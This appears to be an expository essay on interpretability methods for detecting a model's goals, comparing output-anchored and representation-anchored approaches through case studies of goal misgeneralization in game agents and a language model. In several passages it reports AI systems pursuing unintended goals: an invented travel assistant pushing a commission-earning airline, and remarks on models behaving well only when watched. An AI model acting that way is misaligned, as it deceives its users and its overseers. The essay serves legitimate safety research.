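# Output-Anchored and Representation-Anchored Interpretability for Finding a Model's Goals

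## Two places to start looking for a model's goals

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. People hope to use it to find out what goals a model is pursuing. Developers train a model toward certain behavior, but training doesn't guarantee that the model will have the goals they intended. Observing its behavior may not reveal its goals either, since a model with a different goal may behave well whenever doing so serves that goal. Researchers therefore look inside the model, and they can start in one of two places. They can take something the model did and trace the internal computation that caused it, or they can first catalogue what the model represents and then search the catalogue for goals.

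An odd behavior illustrates the choice of where to start. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, move through a maze of text characters to a goal square, one step per answer. In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a locked door, and it did so every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three out of four of its wrong steps led toward the key. It is unclear from this whether collecting keys is one of the model's goals. The researchers guess that the training text linked keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal square doesn't always override this link.

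Someone working from the output would pick one of those wrong steps, say an UP toward the key where the shortest route went RIGHT, and turn it into a number: the log-probability of UP minus the log-probability of RIGHT. The job is then to find which parts of the network's computation pushed that number up, and what those parts stand for. (A practical wrinkle is that GPT-OSS-20B reasons in text before it moves, and by the end of the reasoning the move is practically certain. The point in the reasoning where the key first comes up might be a better place to start.)

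Someone working from representations would start by recording the network's internal states over many mazes, and probably over a lot of other text too, rather than by examining the wrong step. They would sort these states into things the model keeps track of and look through the result for anything goal-like, such as an entry for "object worth collecting". Arghal and colleagues did a version of this. They trained small classifiers to read off, from the internal states, whether each square of the maze held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The result was a blurry map that placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. But the classifiers had no label for keys, so this search could not have found the model's pull toward keys, however strong it was.

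Output-anchored interpretability means starting from a particular output or action and tracing the internal computation that caused it. Representation-anchored interpretability means starting from what the model represents internally, whatever it outputs, and looking there for goals. The names describe only where the researcher starts, and many methods mix the two. Both approaches are white-box, meaning that they use the model's activations and weights as well as its inputs and outputs. Output-anchored work is easy to confuse with black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs.

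Published taxonomies draw similar distinctions, but not exactly this one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) contrasts explaining specific outputs with interpreting latent representations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) separates research that takes a network apart and asks what each part does from research that starts with a human concept and looks for the part that matches. These two kinds of research differ in whether somebody has to name the concept in advance, which matters a great deal for finding goals but is a separate question from where to start.

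### What would count as finding a goal

Whether either search has succeeded depends on what a goal is, and two rather different accounts are in circulation.

On the predictive account, which owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict what the system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, which moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. Assume that the mouse is after the cheese but makes mistakes, tune the assumed rate of mistakes until the predictions fit as well as they can, and compare the result with a coin flip:

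$$\text{goal-directedness} = \max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi'(d\mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

Here $s$ is where the cheese is, $d$ is the direction the mouse goes, the average is over the mouse's actual behavior, and $\pi'$ ranges over cheese-seekers of every level of competence. The best of them predicts the mouse with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, but so does a mouse that always runs away from it. When nobody knows the goal, the method searches a class of candidate goals for the one that predicts best, so it can only find a goal in that class.

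The mechanistic account treats a goal as an internal state that selects actions. Philosophers had a version of this disagreement long before language models. Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behavior alone, while David Lewis let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person, including facts about the brain.

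The two accounts set different standards for finding a goal. On the predictive account, a researcher has found the goal once a description of it predicts the model's behavior in situations that weren't used to form the description. Looking inside the network may produce a good guess faster, but the researcher still judges the guess by behavior. On the mechanistic account, the researcher has to identify the internal state and show that changing it changes which actions the model takes on more than one prompt.

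Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that both approaches face problems. No measure settles how specifically to describe a goal, such as whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also object to the mechanistic account because very different internals can implement the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse that only ever tracks something yellow reliably ends up at the cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier reading the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. This result is weaker evidence against interpretability than it might seem, because the classifier read raw weights from separately trained toy networks, while interpretability methods mostly read activations within a single network.

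But the slicing problem seems real, and it favors a permissive definition. A goal (or objective) is what a model's behavior is directed at across situations, whether or not a single internal state encodes it. A matching internal state is then evidence for the goal, often very good evidence. An unanticipated objective is a goal that was not among the investigators' hypotheses when the search began. These goals matter most for safety, since people can at least write a test for a goal they have already thought of.

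Chalmers raises two recurring difficulties. First, a list of active concepts doesn't amount to a goal. "Kill" and "humans" may both be active in a model that represents an instruction not to kill humans, and even a complete statement may represent a belief rather than a goal. Second, a goal can be dormant. A person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. By analogy, an active goal should show up in a network's activations, while a dormant one exists only in its weights until some input activates it.

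### Reading representations

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token. This list is called an activation, written $h$ below. In GPT-OSS-20B, an activation has 2,880 entries, so we can picture it as a point or an arrow in a 2,880-dimensional space. A feature is a direction or unit in that space that represents something a person can name.

Individual units, or neurons, are the obvious candidates for features, but mostly poor ones, because one neuron may respond to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that has more things to represent than dimensions gives each its own direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but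 the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes some interference, which stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading an activation. The researcher collects activations from examples with and without some property, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{property} \mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

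comes out near 1 for the one group and near 0 for the other ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range). The property has to have a name before the fitting starts. And a successful probe shows that the information is readable at that spot, which is weaker than showing that the model reads it there. The maze study ran into exactly this. The probes read the map from a few tokens around the model's reasoning, yet when the researchers overwrote the activations at those tokens, one layer at a time, the model's moves didn't change. They changed only when the researchers overwrote all layers at once, at the tokens of the maze itself or right before the move. What counts as readable also depends on the reader. On mazes of 11 by 11 squares a linear probe got 39% of the squares right, and a small two-layer network got 76%.

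A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The strengths $z_i$ measure how active each entry is, and ReLU turns negative values into zeros. The loss has one term that penalizes bad reconstruction and one that penalizes using many entries, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. The second term pushes the network toward entries that each mean one thing. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used this loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The dictionary comes without descriptions, so they had GPT-4 read passages that activated an entry,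 write a description, and then predict from the description how active the entry would be on other passages. Among the first five entries of one dictionary, predictions from the description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" correlated 0.55 with the real activity. The correlation was 0.19 for "legal terms and court case references" and slightly below zero for "actions performed by a subject or object".

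Dictionaries have since grown much larger. Chalmers describes one that Anthropic built in 2024 for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million entries, of which around 100 are active at a time. It had an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, and entries for just over half of the boroughs of London. The model probably represented the other boroughs too, and the dictionary missed them. A dictionary could miss a goal in the same way. An inactive entry is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that a concept is sometimes split over several entries, or a specialized entry activates in place of a broader one, so that the broad entry stays at zero while the information is present.

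### Measuring what caused an output

Activation patching tests causes directly. Pick a score $m$ on the output, run the model on a prompt $x$, and replace one activation $a$ with the value $a'$ that it had in a run on a different prompt. The effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = m(x;\ a \leftarrow a') - m(x)$$

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and its score is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If replacing a neuron's value on "The teacher" with its value on "The teachers" raises the score a lot, that neuron strongly affects the model's choice of verb.

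The trouble is cost. Each component needs its own run for each prompt, and a dictionary may have millions of entries. So researchers estimate the effect from the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when the activation changes a little:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a m \cdot (a' - a)$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. If there is only one prompt, with no second prompt to compare it to, one can instead estimate the effect of switching the feature off by setting $a' = 0$. The estimate is then the activation times the gradient, up to a minus sign. This product is the feature's attribution, which is roughly how much the feature adds to the score.

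The estimate assumes that the network responds linearly, which is sometimes badly wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation in a robot-control model called $\pi_{0.5}$. For one kind of change to the instruction, the real effect was negative where the gradient predicted the largest positive effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearity in later layers and offer a check that flags components for which this nonlinearity is large relative to the estimate. But Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate for SAE features outside the earliest layers, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026)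 found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. It is sensible to use gradients to draw up a shortlist, then patch everything on it to measure the real effects.

Steering runs the other way, from a representation to behavior. The researcher adds a vector to the activation,

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the strength, and watches what the model does. The vector may be an SAE entry or, in a common recipe that *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes, the difference between the activations on two contrasting sets of examples. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge entry made Claude talk about the bridge obsessively. Not every entry works like that. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes entries that respond to a concept in the input from entries that push the concept into the output, and finds the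 merely responsive ones poor for steering, even when their labels look perfect. A successful edit can mislead as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a constructed case in which a patch changes the answer by a route that the model never uses when left alone.

### Three features and one prompt

An invented example shows how the two starting points can lead to different interpretations of the same activation. A customer asks a travel assistant how to get from Lyon to Milan, and the assistant recommends a particular airline although the train would do. The score is the log-probability of the airline's name minus that of the railway's name. The example involves three dictionary features.

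| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel question | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Favor this airline | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Earn a commission | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Anyone who ranks the features by activation puts the travel question first. That is true and useless: the prompt is about travel. Tracing from the output puts the airline feature first, because a faint activation with a steep gradient contributes more than a strong activation with a shallow one. (It is still an estimate. Setting the airline feature to zero and rerunning the model would show whether the score really drops by about 1.)

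Neither ranking finds the commission feature. Nothing in this prompt mentions commissions, so the feature is inactive and contributes nothing, even though it would have a stronger effect than either of the others if it were active. If another customer's booking form mentions a commission, and the feature's activation rises to 3 while its gradient stays the same, its attribution becomes 9. An investigator who had only the Lyon prompt would have reported a preference for one airline and missed the assistant's fuller goal. Sorting by gradient alone would have put the commission feature first among the three, but in a dictionary of millions of features, many inactive ones have large gradients. The feature is in the catalogue whatever the current prompt is, so someone reading the labels could find it without ever having seen a bad recommendation.

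If the dictionary never learned the commission feature, the Lyon prompt can't reveal the gap, because the feature was at zero there anyway and both rankings come out as before. On the prompt with the commission, the model's activation contains the commission direction at strength 3, but the dictionary has no entry for it. Some of it may leak into neighboring entries, such as one for money. The rest ends up in the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues keep this error separate when they trace an output, and here it would account for up to 9 units of attribution, compared with 1.4 from the two named features. The investigator learns that most of the cause lies outside the dictionary, but not what it is. Someone who only reads the catalogue gets no comparable warning, because there is always some error, between 1 and 15% of the variance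 in the dictionaries of Marks and colleagues.

Careless editing makes things worse. If the investigator replaces the whole activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, minus the airline feature, the commission direction disappears too. The recommendation flips, and the investigator wrongly attributes the whole change to the airline feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by changing only the chosen entries and leaving the reconstruction error in place, $h' = h + D(z'-z)$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions.

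### Where the methods fall, and the case for each start

Two questions place a method well enough: where it starts, and whether somebody has to name the goal first.

| | Goal named beforehand | Goal not named beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from an output | Activation patching between prompts that differ in the suspected goal | Gradient attribution over all features; attribution graphs |
| Starts from representations | Linear probes; steering with a vector built from examples of the suspected goal | Sparse autoencoders; natural language autoencoders; comparing a model before and after training |

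Attribution graphs show which features contributed to one output and how they influenced each other, while natural language autoencoders, a method from Anthropic, turn activations into readable text. These categories overlap. A researcher can patch every component in turn without a particular goal in mind, although choosing the comparison prompt usually introduces some hypothesis. Gradient attribution over SAE features uses a representation-anchored vocabulary, but it is output-anchored because the output determines which features researchers examine.

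Only the methods in the right-hand column can reveal an unanticipated objective on their own. Marks and colleagues complain that earlier fine-grained methods made researchers "begin with the answer", and Chalmers makes much the same criticism of probes and of causal tracing, a form of patching. He considers SAEs more open-ended but doubts that they pick out goals rather than concepts.

The argument for starting from representations is mostly about coverage. Outputs exist only for the situations that somebody sampled, so a goal that stays dormant in all of them leaves nothing to trace. This problem is worse if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. A catalogue of representations built from a broad range of text doesn't require observing the model act on the goal, though the text still has to contain something that activates it.

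One worry is that a catalogue may be incomplete and doesn't show which of its entries drive behavior. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* develops the second point, arguing that taking activations apart layer by layer probably finds features of the *activations*, which are patterns in the data that happen to survive inside the network, rather than the features the network computes with. In an example from the discussion of the paper, data lie along a curve in a plane, and a layer only rotates the plane. A dictionary would split the curve into separate features, but the layer would treat none of them specially. Others replied that one can always intervene on a feature and see whether the output changes, which is fair but means relying on the output again.

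Starting from an output supplies that link, and it can expose causes that nobody named in advance. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor was male and every nurse female. They traced its decisions to SAE features and had a person delete the features that looked irrelevant to the job. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%. The researchers had planted the gender shortcut, but the procedure didn't require anyone to know about it. However, the shortcut operated in every decision, so this result is little evidence that the procedure would find a dormant goal.

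Arguments of this kind don't settle which starting point works better on real models. Comparing investigations might, if we ask of each one what the investigators knew beforehand, where they started the search, which step revealed the content of the goal, and what confirmed it. For the model that collects useless keys, the researchers put the key in the maze themselves, so a pull toward keys was already among their hypotheses. They started from behavior and found the pull by counting pickups, without looking inside the model. Nothing has yet confirmed their explanation about keys and games, because the probes read a map without keys on it and the patching experiments moved only the agent or the goal square.

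## Game-playing networks: a maze solver and a Sokoban player

Games are convenient for testing both starting points because the networks that play them are small and their behavior is easy to observe. The networks in this section all learned by reinforcement learning. They tried moves and received points, and training adjusted their weights to make high-scoring moves more likely. The trained network, called a policy, takes in the screen and outputs a probability for each move. Developers choose the points and the levels, but they don't write a goal into the policy. They hope it ends up pursuing the one they intended.

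### Skilled play toward the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed how that hope can fail. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent dodged and jumped as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

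They call this goal misgeneralization: in new situations, the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck or dies in a new level has failed in a more ordinary way. To separate the two failures, the researchers compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent took. Either the agent was pursuing some reward $R$, or it was following some fixed rule $d$ without any goal:

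$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent scores badly but the first explanation fits its behavior better than the second. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so the first fits much better. For an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed, the values were 72 and 69, so the second explanation, which involves no goal, fits better. The same method can rank the candidate rewards by how well each explains the path. It is a version of the predictive account of goals and has the same limit, because the sum includes only the rewards that someone listed. In the grid world, the list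 had one reward for each accessible square.

Another of their agents resembles the language model that picked up useless keys. It moved through a maze with keys and chests and got points only for opening chests, which used up one key each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

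It is sometimes unclear what counts as the wrong goal. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result in simplified mazes to prepare for testing 100 agents that differed only in random seed. The original training did not distinguish color from shape, so there may be no fact about which the agent was pursuing before it had to choose.

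Small changes to the training levels can keep an agent from learning the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behavior, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. But someone first has to suspect that the coin's position matters. In these experiments, the researchers had built the ambiguity into the levels, so they could guess in advance which wrong goal the agent would learn, and its behavior in altered levels confirmed the guess.

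### Tracing a value estimate

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how many points are still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to judge the actor's moves. The critic's output is an attractive starting point for output-anchored work because it is a single number for how well the game is going, and researchers can look for what on the screen makes it go up.

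The 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision* answers this for a CoinRun model. The method attributes the value estimate to activations in a hidden layer and uses non-negative matrix factorization, which rewrites those activations as sums of a few recurring patterns. Many of these patterns detect objects in the game, so a viewer can see which objects raised or lowered the estimate in any frame. Nobody has to name the objects beforehand, but a person still has to recognize what each pattern responds to.

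Langosco and colleagues used a simpler version on their own agent, taking the gradient of the critic's value estimate with respect to the pixels. The gradient was at least as strong at the wall at the end of the level as at the coin. That alone doesn't show much, because the coin and the wall always appear together in the training levels and a critic can rely on either. The researchers then compared the value estimates on 950 images with and without a coin. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

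The wall isn't the agent's goal either, even though tracing the value estimate points to it. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that pursued the highest estimate would have stopped there.

After training, the actor picks the moves on its own. Someone who had traced only the value estimate would have reported that the goal was to reach the end wall, which describes the critic fairly but wrongly predicts what the agent does. Tracing back from a move would avoid this mistake but might be less informative, because if the agent simply runs right wherever it is, there may be no object on the screen to trace the move to.

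### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) searches for goals in a network that Langosco's team had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and steers a mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In a few mazes it reaches neither.

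The researchers first looked for a pattern in the mouse's behavior. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at some square, which they call the decision square. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese the closer the cheese was to the corner, and the closer it was to the decision square, both in steps and in a straight line.

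The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because walls may block the line and an ideal maze solver would only count steps. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that *seeing* cheese nearby makes the network pursue it. The evidence for this is rather weak, since leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%, and its effect was zero or reversed in four of the 13 networks they compared. There is better evidence that the choice between cheese and corner depends on the maze in a partly predictable way.

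The researchers then looked inside the network. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly overlays the maze. They moved the cheese around, looked at these grids, and found eleven channels that activate where the cheese is. This was a representation-anchored search for a concept they had named in advance.

To check the eleven channels, they overwrote them with activations from a different maze. If the cheese lay in the same place in both mazes, the mouse's preferred move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases. If the cheese lay in different places, it changed in 40%. The channels therefore affect the mouse mostly through the location of the cheese, though apparently not only through that. The contrast is much weaker when one averages over every square of the maze, where many moves don't depend on the cheese. There the probabilities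 of the moves shifted by 0.88% on average when the cheese lay in the same place and by 1.26% when its place was random. (For eleven other channels, picked at random, the numbers were 0.60% and 0.54%.)

The best-known result is an edit of a single activation. The researchers picked a square, found the matching spot in channel 55, and set that one activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this works, they took the shortest path to the chosen square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of its moves:

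$$P = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of making the right move at step $i$. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for the edit in channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit in all eleven channels. Because of the $t$-th root, these are per-step figures, and the chance of making every move right is much lower. For ten moves in a row, it is about 1.3% at 0.647 per step and about 2.6% at 0.695. A mouse that makes a wrong move can still turn around and reach its destination, however.

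Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in some way the researchers didn't find. The edits worked less well the farther the square was from the path to the top-right corner. The network still tended to head for that corner, and the eleven channels don't explain this tendency.

Mini and colleagues found a way to strengthen the mouse's pull toward the top-right corner. They changed a maze so that the mouse could get farther into that corner, subtracted the network's activations on the original maze from those on the changed one, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. If the vector represented the strength of the network's goal of reaching the corner, one would expect subtracting it to make the mouse less likely to go there, but it didn't. The network has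 two goals, and researchers have found circuits only for the one its developers intended. They knew about the unintended goal from the mouse's behavior, but they haven't found the mechanism behind it.

This is plausibly because the cheese moves from maze to maze while the corner is always in the same place. The network has to work out the cheese's location every time and keep the result in its activations, where a researcher can find it. But training can build a tendency to head for the corner into the weights without any activation that represents the corner or the goal of reaching it.

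It is also doubtful whether the cheese channels amount to a goal. The researchers made a second steering vector by subtracting the activations without the cheese from the activations with it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse ignore the cheese, usually as if the cheese had been removed from the maze. Adding it did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results fit a representation of *where the cheese is* better than one of wanting cheese, and a mouse that avoided cheese would also need to know where it is.

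### Reading plans in Sokoban

Sokoban takes much more foresight than running through a maze. The player must push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one careless push may make the level unsolvable. A network called DRC plays it well. The version in these studies has three layers, each with 32 channels laid out over the board, and runs through them three times before each move. It solves more levels when given extra computing time before its first move, which suggests that it plans ahead, even though nobody built a planner into it.

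Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan with linear probes. They guessed that a planner would keep track of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square of one layer, and it did far better than a probe on the raw board. When they drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, and changed when one of them turned out to be blocked.

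The arrows also influence what the player does. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, and added vectors from the probes to the activations:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ holds the activations at one square, and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for answer $k$. The intervention added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. When the intervention targeted a box's route, the success rate was 56 to 81%. Vectors from untrained probes worked about a third of the time or less.

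Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard levels that the player can't solve greedily. Their probe for box directions predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They then edited activations to change the probes' outputs and counted how often the player's moves matched the new outputs. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels hold the arrows directly, and edited those channels instead of using probes.

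| Edited property | Probe's F1 score | Probe edits that worked, average | Probe edits that worked, best case | Channel edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 53.2% |
| Next box to push | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% | |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% | |

The F1 score measures how well a probe predicts, with a maximum of 100. The best case counts an edit as successful if the researchers could get the player to make *any* of the alternative moves without an obvious blunder. The probes for the next box and the player's direction predict about equally well, but edits made with either probe have little effect. The network may make little use of these properties when choosing moves, or the probes may have found the wrong directions in the network's activations. For the player's direction,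 the second explanation must be at least partly right, because edits to the channels worked much better.

The 2025 study also explains how the network builds its routes. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights that connect the channels and found small patterns, which they call plan extension kernels. When "push right" is active on one square, for example, these kernels activate it on the next square along. Some kernels extend a route forward from a box, and others extend one backward from a target. Walls contribute negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

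Two experiments support this account. The researchers sorted the 96 channels into 59 that hold routes and 37 that don't, and stopped one group at a time from carrying information over from earlier computation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when the route channels lost this memory and by 10.5% when the others did. Removing it from a random 37 of the route channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to group size. The researchers also multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, and the network solved a 40×40 level after training only on 10×10 boards. In their view, the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation". That somewhat understates the evidence for the box-direction probe, since edits made with it worked almost as often as theirs.

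### Does a plan reveal a goal?

An overseer who can read an agent's plan 50 moves ahead has time to intervene. But several goals can lead to the same plan. If the CoinRun agent had a readable plan to run to the right-hand end of a training level, its goal could be to reach the coin, to reach the wall, or just to go right.

How the agent responds when its plan is disrupted may reveal more about its goal. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that when they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Edits that would have made the agent push a box into a spot the box couldn't leave also tended to fail. We would expect this behavior if the plan is only a means to getting boxes onto the targets. A simpler explanation, which the researchers also raise, is that they edited only the activations at the current square, and those at all the other squares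 still contradicted the edit.

The backward half of a route starts at a target because the weights that read the screen respond to the target's color and activate the neighboring squares. Someone who understood these weights could work out where the network's routes lead without watching it play. No other result on these game-playing networks comes as close to identifying a goal from a network's internals.

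However, part of what the network pursues has no internal state that represents it. Training deducts 0.1 points for each step, and the network generally prefers short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the route channels don't encode length. Routes grow a few squares at a time, and the network takes the shorter one because it connects first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. A catalogue of the network's features would therefore omit this preference, although it affects how the network plays.

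They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning, and treat the route channels as its learned value function. A year earlier, a team with several of the same members had failed to find the value of each plan with a probe. That team concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The two findings are compatible if the routes compete square by square and no part of the network scores a complete plan. Whether such a network counts as a mesa-optimizer then depends on how strictly one defines the term.

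These studies are weaker evidence than they look that interpretability can find unanticipated objectives. Bush and colleagues used their knowledge of Sokoban's rules to choose concepts that a planner would need. The 2025 team took a more open-ended approach, starting from the channels and labeling them by inspection, but their labels (boxes, the player, targets, the next move) also come from the game. They found no label for 21 of the 96 channels. If the network had an extra goal that nobody had thought of, it could easily go unnoticed in those channels.

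While watching the network play, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses points. They suspected that it was circling to gain time to plan. Giving it six free steps of computation before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles. A probe they had built for another purpose showed that the network's plan was worse than usual when a circle began, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68 at matched moments, and then improved faster than usual. When they retrained the network with an option to wait that carried a smaller penalty than moving, waiting replaced many of the circles. The behavior and the probe results are more convincing together, because circling alone could have meant that the network was confused, and without seeing it nobody would have looked for stalling in the network's representations.

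### Searching for the objective itself

Some researchers would like to find the objective directly. They argued in 2023 that an agent can't choose actions that lead to its target unless it has some information about the target. A thermostat, for example, must contain its target temperature, or it couldn't turn on the heating at the right time. They define an objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selecting process uses, and hope that an overseer could read it before the agent achieves it.

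Their clearest example is an imaginary planner that moves a mouse to a star. It simulates possible plans and scores where each would leave the mouse:

$$V = -\big(|m_x - s_x| + |m_y - s_y|\big)$$

The coordinates $m$ and $s$ give the positions of the mouse and the star. An overseer who can isolate $V$ only has to look for the state that scores highest, which is the mouse on the star, and doesn't need to have guessed beforehand that the star is the goal.

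The approach is harder to apply to real networks. The CoinRun agent has a clearly labeled value function, and the state that scores highest has the agent touching the end wall, which the agent runs straight through. Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that the value function doesn't select the actions, but the overseer then has to find the part that does, and the proponents concede that they have no method for this. It is unclear whether the Sokoban network has a separate scoring part to isolate.

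The proponents tested a rougher method on maze networks from Langosco's team. They trained probes to locate the cheese from the activations at successive layers, and expected its location to stay readable in the later layers only if the network used it to choose its moves. This worked to a degree. The cheese's location was more readable in the middle and later layers of a cheese-seeking network than in those of a corner-seeking or untrained one. The location of a red gem in the same maze was about as hard to read as in an untrained network. Someone using the probes would have correctly identified the cheese, rather than the gem, as the cheese-seeking network's goal.

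But the method needs a list of possible targets to choose from, and it can't distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it. It also failed to detect the goal of going to the top-right corner, because all of the networks represented that location. Mini and colleagues had earlier had trouble with the same goal, using different tools.

The proponents had also described their probes as measuring the mutual information between the activations and the location of the cheese, and a commenter pointed out that this can't be right. A network computes its activations $h$ from the screen $x$, so for any location $L$

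$$I(L;h) \le I(L;x)$$

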